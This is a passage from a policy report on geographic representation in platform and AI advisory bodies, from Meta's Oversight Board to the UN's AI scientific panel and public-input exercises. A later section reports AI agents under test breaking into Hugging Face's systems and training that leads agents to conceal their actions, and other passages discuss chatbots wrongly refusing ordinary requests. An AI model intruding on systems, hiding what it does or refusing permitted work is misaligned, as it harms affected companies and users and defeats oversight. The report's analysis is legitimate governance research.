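Twitter, now called X, set up its council in February 2016, when it had 320 million users. It announced more than 40 founding organisations and experts from 13 regions, but these figures don't show how many came from each region. The anti-bullying charity Cybersmile expected members to advise on new safety products and policies (*Forming a New Trust & Safety Council with Twitter*, 2016). Within days of the council's launch, openDemocracy's *Just another ‘black box’?* called the approach "more problematic than adequate".

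The council grew to around 100 organisations, according to Ortutay (2022) of the Associated Press, but its members did not gain more say. In 2019 some of them complained in a letter to Twitter's leaders that the company no longer told them about policy and product changes in advance. In CDT's *Joint Statement on the Disbanding of the Twitter Trust and Safety Council* (2022), former members stressed that they had never made decisions about particular posts or accounts. They also had no say in how much Twitter invested in dealing with illegal content, such as images of child sexual abuse.

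Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. Three members of its Trust and Safety Council resigned in early December, saying users' safety was declining. The rest were due to meet Twitter's staff on December 12. Less than an hour beforehand, they received an email dissolving the council, according to a member quoted by Gizmodo. Twitter told them that the council was "not the best structure" for outside advice, as Silicon UK's *Twitter Disbands Trust and Safety Council, As Former Executive Threatened* reports. Twitter promised small meetings and "regional contacts" instead, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists, a council member (CPJ, 2022).

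A regional contact may learn more about Kenya than a global council would. But organisations that meet the company one at a time can't easily compare what it tells them or object together.

Members also took some of the blame for decisions they had no power to make. The joint statement accused Twitter's leaders of spreading disinformation about the council's role, and the member quoted by Gizmodo said that Twitter staff's actions had affected several members' personal safety. AI companies should consider this risk when they publish advisers' names, especially for advisers in countries where the police offer little protection.

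### TikTok's regional councils

TikTok created advisory councils for the United States in March 2020, Asia-Pacific in September 2020 and Europe in March 2021. It later added others, including one for sub-Saharan Africa. Members are mostly academics and people who run nonprofits, with expertise in subjects such as child safety, hate speech and misinformation.

Regional councils put less pressure on any one member to speak for a whole country or continent. The only Indonesian on a global council may be the only member who can tell whether a claim about Indonesia is right, while on a regional council a Malaysian might also be able to. But a region such as Asia-Pacific is too large for council members to know all of it well.

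TikTok has credited its councils, in general terms, with helping to shape its policies. This is the company's own account, and it does not show that an objection from one region changed a particular rule. TikTok could test this by asking each council separately the same question, such as whether to remove a video that celebrates a 16-year-old's wedding. If it published their answers and its decision, outsiders could compare the panels, which they could not do in OpenAI's adult mode case.

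### How Meta's Oversight Board hears a case

The bylaws of the Oversight Board (2025) require members from seven regions: the United States and Canada; Latin America and the Caribbean; Europe; sub-Saharan Africa; the Middle East and North Africa; Central and South Asia; and Asia Pacific and Oceania. If a region loses its last member, the Board can keep working but has six months to find a replacement. Members serve three-year terms, for up to nine years in total. The Board now proposes and votes on its own new members, and the managers of its legal entity then appoint them.

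Five of the first 20 Oversight Board members, whom Meta announced in 2020, were American. This gave the United States a parity ratio of about 6, half its ratio on Google's cancelled ethics council. Americans hold a larger share of the leading positions. Three of the five co-chairs who signed the board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) worked at American universities, a ratio of about 14. The co-chairs set the agenda for meetings and take turns leading the committees that choose cases and new members.

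The Board was meant to grow to about 40 members, according to TechAfrica News (2020), but had only 21 in December 2025. The *Public Consultation Report* (2019) from Facebook (now Meta) records the objection that even 40 people could not represent every view on free speech.

The Oversight Board's *Rulebook for Case Review and Policy Guidance* (2024) sets out how a case proceeds:

1. A user appeals against Meta's decision to remove a post or leave it up, or Meta refers a case itself.
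2. The Board's staff draw up a longlist, and a committee of members cuts it to a shortlist.
3. Meta's lawyers can remove cases that the bylaws exclude, such as ones where a review could expose the company to criminal liability.
4. The committee chooses cases by majority vote.
5. Five members hear each case. At least one must come from the region that the post mainly affects.
6. The whole Board reviews the panel's draft and must approve it by majority vote before publication.

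The Board aims to decide cases within 90 days, or 30 if they are urgent. Only the ruling on the post binds Meta, but the company must also respond publicly to the Board's wider recommendations within 60 days.

The rule on regional members ensures that someone from the region takes part, but that person has only one of the panel's five votes. The regions are also large, so a Pakistani member could fill the regional seat in a case about India, and an Egyptian in a case about Iran. To make up for this, the Board can commission research on a post's language, culture and politics, and it invites public comments. It received more than 11,000 in its first five years.

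The Oversight Board issued more than 50 rulings in 2023 and overturned Meta's original decision in about 90% of them, according to its *2023 Annual Report* (2024). The Board looks for difficult cases, and some of its rulings concern posts on which Meta had already reversed its decision after the Board showed interest, so the figure does not measure how often Meta's decisions are wrong overall.

### Where appeals come from

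People in rich countries file most of the appeals. The table compares each region's share in 2024 with its approximate share of the world's population.

| Region | Share of appeals | Share of world population | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Canada | 33% | 5% | 7 |
| Europe | 25% | 9% | 3 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 12% | 8% | 1.5 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 6% | 6% | 1 |
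| Asia Pacific and Oceania | 14% | 30% | 0.5 |
| Central and South Asia | 7% | 25% | 0.3 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 3% | 15% | 0.2 |

World population is an imperfect comparison because China blocks Facebook and many Africans are not online. But India has more Facebook users than any other country, so internet access cannot explain South Asia's low figure.

Sub-Saharan Africa's share of appeals to the Board has risen, mainly because North Americans now file fewer than half as many appeals as before. Nigerian Tribune reported that in the Board's first 14 months, 49.4% of appeals came from the United States and Canada and 1.7% from sub-Saharan Africa. That works out at about 1,300 appeals a month from sub-Saharan Africa, compared with about 1,400 in 2024, while the total from all regions has fallen.

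The Oversight Board does not have to choose cases in proportion to appeals. It issued 65 decisions in 2024, about one for every 8,600 appeals, so it had plenty of African cases to choose from. A background document from the Board lists linguistic and geographic diversity among the Board's criteria for selecting cases, and its rulings have covered posts from many countries, including Cambodia, Haiti, Nigeria and Peru.

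An AI company that relies on users to report bad answers should expect a similar imbalance. If it fixes the most frequently reported faults first, it will mostly fix those that bother Americans and Europeans. It could easily copy the Board's practice of choosing some cases because of where they come from.

### How many recommendations Meta carries out

Estimates of how often Meta follows the Board's wider recommendations range from 19% to 80%, depending on what counts as following one.

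| Who is counting | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The Board | Published information shows that Meta carried out the recommendation in full | 19% of 317 |
| The Board | Published information shows that Meta carried it out in full or in part | 34% of 317 |
| The Board | Meta has carried it out, is working on it or says it already does it | 74% of 317 |
| Meta | Meta has committed to carrying it out or to exploring whether it can | 80% of 326 |

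The first three rows come from the Board's 2024 report and the last from Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). In December 2025, the Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* stated that Meta had "implemented 75%" of the recommendations. This overstates the Board's figures, which include work in progress and changes that Meta had published no evidence for.

Meta also marks recommendations complete when it has carried them out only in part. The Board had asked it to publish the number of accounts it restricts, by region and country. In an appendix to its report on the second half of 2025, Meta marked this recommendation complete while acknowledging that it had been only partly carried out. The figures it cited cover only the member states of the European Union. A count of the recommendations marked complete would therefore not show that users in Nigeria and Brazil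 still lacked the information.

The Board has published evidence for the lowest of these figures, the 60 recommendations that Meta fully carried out. The advice, Meta's reply and the result are all on record. None of the AI companies' panels has a comparable record.

### Advice on particular words

Two of the Board's best-documented successes depended on the meaning of a phrase in another language. People often translate the Arabic word *shaheed* as "martyr". Meta used to remove posts that applied it to anyone on its list of dangerous people, because it assumed the word was praise. *Shaheed* led to more removals under Meta's content policies than any other single word.

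Meta asked the Board for advice and was told in 2024 that *shaheed* has several meanings and is not always a compliment. A news report might use it for someone who died violently. The Board recommended allowing the word unless the post praised the person or showed other signs of violence. Meta adopted most of the advice.

The Board's staff then compared posts from March to August 2024 with posts from October 2024 to April 2025, and found 19.5% more widely viewed posts per day containing the word in the second period. The new rule probably contributed, but Israel killed Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, in late September 2024 and Hamas's leader, Yahya Sinwar, in mid-October. Many people would have used the word about them under any rule that allowed it, so the increase does not measure the effect of the rule alone.

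The other phrase was *marg bar Khamenei*, a slogan from the 2022 protests in Iran against the country's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. It literally means "death to Khamenei", and Meta had treated it as a threat. The Board argued that protesters were using it to mean "down with Khamenei". Meta agreed to allow it in that context, and Instagram posts containing the slogan rose by 29% across the same pages, groups and accounts.

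Both cases are good evidence that the Board had influence, because Meta changed a written rule after the Board criticised it. They are weaker evidence that the members' countries of origin made the difference. Meta employs many Arabic speakers, who knew what *shaheed* means, and the company had reviewed the rule in 2020 without agreeing on a change. It seems to have needed a way to settle the argument more than it needed knowledge. A board of well-informed Americans might have settled it too, although Arabic speakers may have had less reason to trust the result.

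The Board has also led Meta to add local knowledge elsewhere. Meta commissioned an independent review of its treatment of posts about Israel and the Palestinians after the Board called for one. The reviewers found that a shortage of staff with the right language skills had contributed to wrongful removals of Palestinians' posts and had let antisemitic posts through. Meta said it would hire more moderators who could read the relevant dialects, and it introduced software to detect hateful posts in Hebrew.

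The Board's 21 members cannot monitor every country themselves, but they can make Meta listen to people who do. In a case about gang violence in Haiti, the Board criticised Meta for responding slowly to its Trusted Partners, a network of nonprofits and researchers in 113 countries who warn the company about dangerous posts. Meta resolved 69% of their reports within five days in spring 2022 and 81% two years later, while receiving four times as much material.

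### Why members' effect on rulings is hard to study

Outside researchers cannot compare panels to find out whether members' regions affect the Board's rulings, because the Board keeps each panel's membership confidential. It does this partly to protect members from retaliation, which makes sense for a member who rules against a government that jails its critics.

The way the Board forms panels could make a good experiment. According to TechAfrica News, it assigns members at random, but every panel must include someone from the affected region. Some panels will therefore have one member from the region and others two or three. If the Board let researchers see old panel lists under a confidentiality agreement, they could check whether panels with more regional members overturned Meta's decisions more often, or cited local history more in their reasons. The researchers would also need the panels'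 drafts, because the full Board's review of each draft would hide some of the differences.

### What Meta decided without the Board

In January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on hateful speech and announced the end of its fact-checking programme in the United States. It no longer banned users from calling gay people mentally ill or women "household objects or property", as The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025) reports. Meta did not ask its Oversight Board for an advisory opinion first. In April, after the new rules had taken effect, the Board rebuked the company and made 17 recommendations.

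Meta did consult the Board that autumn about expanding Community Notes, which let users add context to misleading posts, beyond the United States. In September 2026 Meta announced tests in 16 Latin American countries, and the Board's co-chairs responded with a public statement. They issued another in October. *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (Combs, 2026) reports that they criticised Meta for removing material connected with an American protest movement and with Brazil's election, and that Meta blamed technical faults. These statements can embarrass Meta but, unlike a ruling on a post, do not bind it.

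Meta also pays for the Board, through a trust from which it cannot take money back. It committed $130 million in 2020 and another $150 million in 2022, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*. The trust protects members from punishment for past rulings but does not oblige Meta to add more money. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that by April 2026 Meta had cut the Board's funding and told members it might stop paying after 2028. Platformer's sources also said that Meta was referring fewer cases.

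Quartz (2026) reports that in May Meta committed enough money to keep the Board running through 2028, but that half of the smaller part of the 2028 funding had not yet arrived. The Board's remit has grown. MLex's *Meta’s account bans raise human-rights concerns, its Oversight Board says* (2026) reports that in June the Board issued its first ruling on whether Meta had been right to disable a user's account.

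The Board also wants to work with AI companies. Quartz reports that this would require changes to the Board's legal documents and that Meta has not moved the process forward. An AI company that wanted a panel with members from seven regions may therefore have to build its own.

### What AI companies could copy

Meta's Oversight Board does better than AI companies' panels on the signs of tokenism that outsiders can check. Its members are paid and serve fixed terms, and Meta must answer them in public. Its main weaknesses are that Meta can refuse some of its information requests and that the Board can do little about decisions Meta doesn't bring to it. Meta has not given similar powers to its four-member AI advisory group.

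An AI company could immediately adopt the 60-day deadline for public replies. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and an outside panel could recommend changes to the wording. Outsiders could then see whether the company had changed the text, but not whether the model's behavior had changed as a result.

The Board's binding rulings are harder to transfer to AI developers. When the Board orders Meta to restore a video from Haiti, anyone can check that the video is back. If a chatbot refuses to translate a eulogy because the text calls the dead man a *shaheed*, ordering the company to produce that translation would achieve little, since the funeral would be over by then. A useful ruling would require the company to stop the model from refusing such requests, and someone would have to test whether the refusals had stopped.

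If 300 varied requests produced no wrongful refusals, the panel could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 1%. Arabic speakers from several countries would have to write the requests, because a eulogy in Morocco may not read like one in Iraq. The company should not see the requests in advance, or it could train the model to pass that test. It would also have to repeat the test on each new model. AI companies release models so often that a ruling issued after 90 days could apply to a model few people still use.

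Most conversations with chatbots are also private. Thousands of people may see a bad post and any of them can report it, but only the user sees a chatbot's bad advice, and a user who is deluded or in crisis may not recognise it as bad. A panel modelled on the Board would therefore miss many harms if it relied on appeals. It would also need samples of conversations from each region, with identifying details removed.

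The seven-region rule would be awkward for a small council. It would take up at least seven seats on a panel of eight, and the company would have to find a child psychiatrist in one region, an addiction specialist in another, and so on. OpenAI could more easily apply the rule to its network of nearly 300 clinicians. For each disputed type of answer, it could pick five clinicians at random, including at least one who practises in the region where the complaint arose, and publish their verdict with its reply.

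## How much influence global South members have in international AI bodies

Governments have set up expert bodies on AI that are far more geographically balanced than any AI company's panel. If membership brings influence, members from Africa, Asia and Latin America should have had some effect on what these bodies publish.

### Who sits on the UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to report annually on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI, and to publish shorter briefs as issues arise. The Philippine news outlet Inquirer reports that António Guterres chose 40 people from more than 2,600 candidates, after a review by the UN's telecommunications, education and digital technology bodies. The Assembly appointed all 40 for three years from February 12, 2026, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General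 Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

The UN's *Panel Members* lists each member's country and, in most cases, employer. The 40 members come from 37 countries, with no more than two from any one country. The table counts them by nationality and then by where they mainly work. Some counts are ranges because four members have posts in two regions or an employer whose location is unclear.

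| Region | Share of world population | Members by nationality | Parity ratio | Members by workplace | Parity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 19% | 8 | 1.1 | 3–4 | 0.4–0.5 |
| Asia, Middle East and Oceania | 60% | 13 | 0.5 | 10–11 | 0.4–0.5 |
| Europe | 9% | 12 | 3.3 | 11–14 | 3.1–3.9 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 8% | 4 | 1.3 | 3 | 0.9 |
| United States and Canada | 5% | 3 | 1.5 | 9–12 | 4.5–6 |

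Counted by nationality, Africa has slightly more than its proportional share of seats, and Asia falls furthest short of its share. Counted by workplace, Africa loses at least half its members, and the United States and Canada have three or four times as many. Four of the eight African members work at universities in Luxembourg, Zurich, Princeton and Halifax, Canada. The members from Iran and from Saint Kitts and Nevis teach in the United States.

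People who move abroad can keep working with institutions in their home countries. Tegawendé Bissyandé, the professor in Luxembourg, co-founded an AI centre at a university in Burkina Faso. Someone who works in a region may also be employed there by an American company. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, the Ethiopian member, runs a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya.

Mexico's representative praised the "solid balance" of the UN's AI panel when the General Assembly voted, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Besides seats for their nationals, developing countries had wanted governments to have a bigger part in nominating experts and a loose link through which to guide the panel's administration. *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, by Tony Oweke, who represented 134 of these countries in the negotiations, says richer countries "fervently opposed" any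 such link because they feared political interference. The resulting panel has good descriptive representation, but its members do not answer to their home countries.

### How the panel wrote its first report

The panel had less than five months to write its first report. In June 2026 its co-chairs described the process to the General Assembly (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). Members ranked seven working groups by how much they could contribute to each, and a volunteer kept each group on schedule. Any member could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. A smaller team, with at least one volunteer from each group, made urgent editorial decisions.

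These rules gave a member from Uganda the same formal access as one from Canada, but members may have differed in how much time and help they had. Most attended two or three meetings a week on top of their jobs. Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded, says several people from its community contributed to the report. A member whose colleagues can find studies and check drafts has an advantage over one who works alone.

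The UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) includes some of what supporters of wider panels would hope for. It argues that countries are unequal in their capacity to influence AI as well as in their access to it. The panel estimates that more than 1,000 languages now have the data and social foundations for AI systems to include them, though developers serve only a small fraction. The panel also warns that safeguards may not fit local patterns of misuse. Its example, which an American panel could easily have left out, is a scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and local languages.

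The panel signed the report as a whole, so outsiders can't tell whether its African members proposed the passage on mobile money scams and weak safeguards in less common languages. Bengio may have known about the scams, and researchers had already published on the weakness of those safeguards.

Critics think other members had more say over the report's priorities. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, object that it gives most prominence to the newest models and catastrophic risk, and much less to the everyday harms and inequalities that existing systems cause. They note that this order matches the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members. Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* similarly links the report's definition of AI to Bengio's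 concern with existential risk. But the panel might have ranked the risks in this order whoever co-chaired it, so the report's resemblance to its co-chair's views is no better proof of influence than a paragraph about East Africa.

The need for agreement also limited what any one member could add. Ressa told the Assembly that when 40 scientists must agree, "you build toward the center", and that the report was therefore "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". A member with evidence of an unusual harm in Burkina Faso had to persuade colleagues who had never seen it. The report states that its members broadly agree with the findings, though not every member endorses every point. It does not say who disagreed about what.

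Tucker and colleagues recommend that the panel publish records of its deliberations and explain how it treats minority views. Such records could show whether the passage on mobile money appeared before or after an African member commented, and how many such suggestions the panel dropped.

### Advisers and writers on the International AI Safety Report

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which Britain commissioned after its 2023 summit. The report has separate groups of advisers and writers. According to a UK government notice, 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and the UN nominate the advisers, who advise Bengio on the report's content and promote its findings at home. Brazil nominated a computer science professor, and Canada nominated its chief science adviser. Australia's place was still empty in July 2025.

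Three of the 30 countries are in Africa: Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. Africa therefore has 10% of the national places but 19% of the world's people, a parity ratio of about 0.5. This is low, but the small councils at OpenAI have no members from African institutions.

The writers were a much narrower group. The interim version, published in May 2024, lists 18 authors. Judging by their employers at the time, nine or ten worked in the United States and most of the others in Canada or Europe. One worked in Hong Kong, one in Beijing, and none in Africa or Latin America. The American parity ratio was about 12 or 13, close to that of the mathematicians' group that advises AI companies.

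Writers have more influence than advisers because they make many small choices that advisers never see. A Kenyan adviser can ask for a paragraph on African languages, but the writer decides which studies it cites and whether it goes in the summary, the only part many ministers will read. The advisers have one advantage over the UN panel's members, because a government chose them and may listen to them when they return.

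### Obstacles to taking part

Two reports explain why people from poorer countries have so little part in governing AI. One of them, *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* by Okolo and Raji, reviews treaties, national strategies and summits and records which countries took part. It shows that Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay helped negotiate the Council of Europe's convention on AI, the first binding treaty on the subject, but by July 2025 none of them had signed it, so they were not bound by it. The review does not establish whether the five countries changed the text or why they had not signed.

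The other report is *Voice and Access in AI*, a 2024 white paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. It examines barriers such as scarce computing power, mostly English training data, and the concentration of skilled people in a few places. It also compares ways for excluded countries to gain access, from building their own models to using existing ones under controlled conditions. It considers that countries with advanced AI may restrict access for security reasons, because the same model can help both a doctor and an attacker. Like Okolo and Raji's chapter, it is a policy analysis and does not measure influence. Chinasa Okolo co-wrote both, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate teams would be.

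The table lists five practical obstacles. There is good evidence that each exists, but nobody has measured how much they affect international bodies' decisions.

| Obstacle | Why it is plausible | What would measure its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Travel money | Okolo and Raji call for travel funds, and Bengio asked governments to pay for more meetings in person | Attendance by country before and after a body starts paying fares |
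| Visas | Canada refused visas to many African researchers invited to a leading AI conference in 2018 and 2019 | Refusal rates among invited experts, and whether those refused could contribute in other ways |
| Language | Many of the leading AI degree courses are taught in English | Whether editors accept fewer suggestions from members who write in a second language |
| Time | Members of the UN panel had two or three meetings a week | Hours worked and drafts written by each member, with details of any paid help |
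| Access to models | Developers choose most of the test data that governments see | Whether members who can run their own tests write more of the technical chapters |

A body can, at little expense, pay for flights in advance, apply for visas months ahead and rotate the time of its online calls so that the same people aren't always up at midnight. Okolo and Raji also suggest rotating leadership positions and creating regional working groups with real decision-making power. These changes would cost little money but would require those now in charge to give up some of their power.

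Other obstacles, such as the emigration of researchers, take decades to remove. Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that 42% of top AI researchers work outside their home countries. The UN panel could easily recruit African nationals, but half of them had already left for universities in richer countries.

### What happened at the climate panel

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has tried to widen its membership for more than thirty years, so its record is the best guide to what geographic balance can achieve. Its authors assess published research. Governments nominate many of these authors, review the drafts and approve the summary line by line.

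In 2011, Ho-Lem, Zerriffi and Kandlikar found that nearly half the world's countries had never supplied an author for the first four assessments of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The share of authors from developing countries and former communist economies then rose slowly, from 37% in the fifth assessment to 44% in the sixth. About 85% of the world's people live in those countries, so the parity ratio (share of authors divided by share of population) rose from roughly 0.4 to 0.5.

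In 2016 Esteve Corbera and colleagues traced the degrees and careers of the people who wrote the part of the IPCC's fifth assessment on reducing emissions. American and British institutions dominated their training, including that of authors from other countries. A small number of authors also regularly wrote papers together. Corbera and colleagues concluded that adding countries may widen the range of viewpoints less than people had assumed.

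This finding is about authors' backgrounds, and authors with similar training may still reach different conclusions. A researcher would need to test whether balance changes the text by comparing the studies cited and policies discussed in chapters on similar subjects with different mixes of authors. That comparison would still be imperfect, because the IPCC puts more African authors on chapters about Africa, which would cite more African research whoever wrote them.

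Authors are limited by the research available to them. Indra Overland and colleagues found in 2022 that about 78% of funding for climate research on Africa from 1990 to 2020 went to institutions in Europe and North America, and less than 15% to African ones. An African author who wants to cite local work may find little of it in print. The UN's AI panel faces the same problem because it too must rely mainly on existing research. Its first report states that evidence on the effects of AI comes mostly from rich, English-speaking settings. The United Nations University (2025) recommends that such scientific bodies draw on local knowledge and social science, which could help them account for harms that no journal has covered.

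The clearest case of developing countries changing an IPCC text came through their governments. For the 1995 assessment, economists estimated the cost of deaths from climate change partly from what people could pay to avoid risk, so a death in a rich country counted for at least ten times as much as one in a poor country. India and other developing countries objected. The authors kept the figures in their chapter, but governments approved a summary stating that there was no consensus on how to value lives across countries.

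The draft, the objection and the revised summary are all on record, so this case reaches the third of the four levels of evidence and probably the fourth. It also explains why developing countries wanted a link between governments and the UN's AI panel. But the power to approve a summary line by line also lets oil producers weaken a sentence about fossil fuels, and Tucker and colleagues call it the climate panel's "sharpest independence problem". The AI panel does not give governments that power, which protects it from Saudi Arabia and the United States but also means India cannot use the method by which it won in 1995.

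### Regional balance and conflicts of interest

A panel can have members from every region who all depend on the same few companies for jobs or grants. Oweke notes that four of the UN panel's forty experts have their main jobs at large American technology firms. These appear to be the members employed by Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce. The UN lists them under France, Germany, Ethiopia and Italy, so a count by nationality includes none of them under the United States.

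Governments raised questions about the panel's impartiality early. Ukraine abstained in the vote to appoint the members because the Russian member also manages part of a large state-owned bank. At the June briefing, the EU asked how the panel handled conflicts of interest when so many members had ties to technology companies or national research institutes. The developing countries' group asked how the panel would include regional perspectives while staying impartial.

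The July report names the panel's donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the technology industry. Tucker and colleagues note that the report doesn't give the amounts or conditions of the donations, or include declarations of members' own interests. They say these omissions are not evidence that donors control the panel. Other scientific bodies do more about members' interests. The European Medicines Agency puts individual declarations in a searchable database, while the IPCC collects them confidentially and has a committee review them.

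More specific criticism came in September, when the British news outlet Byline Times reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it was assessing (Ahmed, 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*). As the headline indicates, the UN responded by acknowledging "conflicts" of interest. Four days earlier it had described the panel as independent and stressed that its findings were not subject to UN review. Both statements can be true, because a panel can be free from UN review and still have ties to donors.

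A conflict of interest is a reason to check a panel's work, but it doesn't show that the work is wrong. The panel's severe assessment of OpenAI that month is hard to reconcile with the idea that donors were using the panel to protect their investments. A conflict could still have subtler effects, such as leading the panel to choose one subject over another, and declarations of interest would help outsiders look for them.

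Adding members from the global South would not solve the problem of members' financial ties to AI companies, and could make it worse if the panel did nothing else. Universities in poorer countries often have less public money for AI research, so a company's grant or free computing time may matter more to a professor in Kampala than to one in Zurich. A panel could reduce the pressure on members by paying them itself, and could require anyone with a stake in a company to leave the room when the panel discusses that company.

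### How these bodies could affect developers

The UN panel has no power over companies, and its mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it. Its most direct contact with a developer so far was its first thematic brief, published on September 21, 2026. The brief covered an incident that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel found that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do.

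A brief like this can embarrass a company or give its safety staff an argument to use with management. There is no public evidence that OpenAI changed anything because of it, and the break-in gave the company strong reasons to tighten its security.

The brief is also weak evidence that members from the global South have influence, because it concerns loss of control, one of the subjects that vary least from place to place. In June the developing countries' group had asked about access to technology, financing and knowledge transfer. A serious incident is a good reason to publish on something else first, but none of the group's questions has yet had its own brief.

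The panel can have more influence through governments, which can use its findings to write laws that companies must obey to sell in a large market. *Architecture Without an Architect?* points out that states still control markets and infrastructure, although a few private companies decide what to build and when to release it. This route is weakest in the United States, where it would matter most. American institutions produced 59 of the 107 notable AI models of 2025, according to the July report, but the American representative told the General Assembly, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies". Small countries may welcome the panel's advice but have too few customers to make a company follow it.

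A third route is through members who work for developers. The researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta could tell the people who train models what they learn from colleagues in Uganda or Chile. This might be the quickest way for a finding to reach a product, but it depends on the same ties to developers that raise doubts about the panel's independence.

Most members from the global South can influence AI developers only slowly and indirectly. A Ugandan member who wanted ChatGPT to give safer answers in Luganda, one of Uganda's main languages, would have to persuade enough of 39 colleagues to include a sentence in a report, and then a government with a large market would have to act on it. A Luganda speaker whom OpenAI pays to write safety tests could affect the model within weeks, if OpenAI uses the tests.

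## Whether changing who is consulted changes the decision

No AI company appears to have published a test in which expert panels with different members answered the same question. The closest evidence from AI comes from public-input exercises, which ask ordinary people rather than chosen experts how a model should behave. Studies of juries, judges and doctors are less directly relevant, but some are much better experiments.

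### What three companies asked the public

| Exercise | Participants | Where they lived | What the company changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | 1,002 | United States | An experimental model, and later one principle for Claude 3 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 1,000 | 19 countries, with a third in the United States | Some wording in its rules for models |
| Meta, October 2023 | 1,545 | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States | Unclear |
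| Meta, October 2024 | Nearly 900 | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | Unclear |
| Meta, 2025 | 319 | United States | Unclear |

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked American adults to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants submitted 1,127 statements, and that 275 remained after moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and irrelevant proposals.

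Software then sorted the voters into two groups, each with similar opinions. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. If 90% of each group agreed, the score was 0.81. If 95% of one group and 60% of the other agreed, it was 0.57. The cut-off for the public's constitution was about 0.72, so only the first statement would get in.

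*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is a kind of majority rule. The multiplication makes it less so, because either group can block a statement by rejecting it. But a minority too small to form its own group, such as American Sikhs, doesn't have that protection.

The same formula would be much stricter in a worldwide exercise. With five opinion groups instead of two, 90% support in every group gives a score of 0.59, and each group would need about 94% support to reach the cut-off. A company that consulted more countries this way without lowering the cut-off could end up with a short list of uncontroversial principles.

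Anthropic trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one from the company and one from the public. The public's constitution shared about half its ideas with the company's, but put more weight on objectivity and on the needs of people with disabilities. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model with Anthropic's constitution declined to answer, while the model with the public's explained why scientists think it was real. The public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test and did equally well in language and mathematics. People who chatted with both models found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were.

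This is good evidence that changing who writes the rules can change a model, but it says nothing about geography because all the participants were American. More than half of the public's principles encouraged good behaviour, while Anthropic's concentrated on discouraging bad behaviour, and this difference in style could account for some of the difference between the models. Anthropic later added a principle about respecting disability rights to Claude 3's constitution and credited the exercise for it.

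### OpenAI's survey in 19 countries

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) tested whether people agreed with the company's Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Participants ranked four possible answers to prompts on contested subjects, and an AI model ranked the same answers by applying the Spec. The study reported that participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

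A third of the survey's participants were in the United States, giving it an American parity ratio of about 8, lower than on any of the AI companies' councils counted by employer. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. OpenAI did not report how much agreement varied by country, but it released the data, so outside researchers could look for differences, at least in the countries with enough participants.

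OpenAI staff turned the disagreements into proposals, and after internal review the company adopted some and rejected or postponed others. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* credit the survey with "several other improvements" to the Model Spec of September 2025. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the survey, gives one example. The Spec had allowed "general" persuasive political content, and the new wording clarified that this meant content for a broad audience, regardless of the politician or party. OpenAI did not adopt two popular requests, which were to allow political messages tailored to particular people and erotica for consenting adults.

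OpenAI got opposite advice on erotica from many of the survey's participants and from its well-being council. But OpenAI acknowledged that participants had judged erotica without considering children's safety or emotional reliance on the chatbot, which were the council's main objections. The disagreement therefore doesn't necessarily show that experts and the public want different things, since participants might have agreed with the council if OpenAI had told them about these risks.

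A follow-up study provides some evidence that geography made little difference to the rankings. Participants in the original survey had also rated and written criteria for a good answer to each prompt. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) used these criteria to score new answers, then asked 982 people to rank the answers. Of those people, 685 had taken part in the original survey and 297 were newcomers from 31 countries. Both groups preferred the higher-scoring answer in a pair a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

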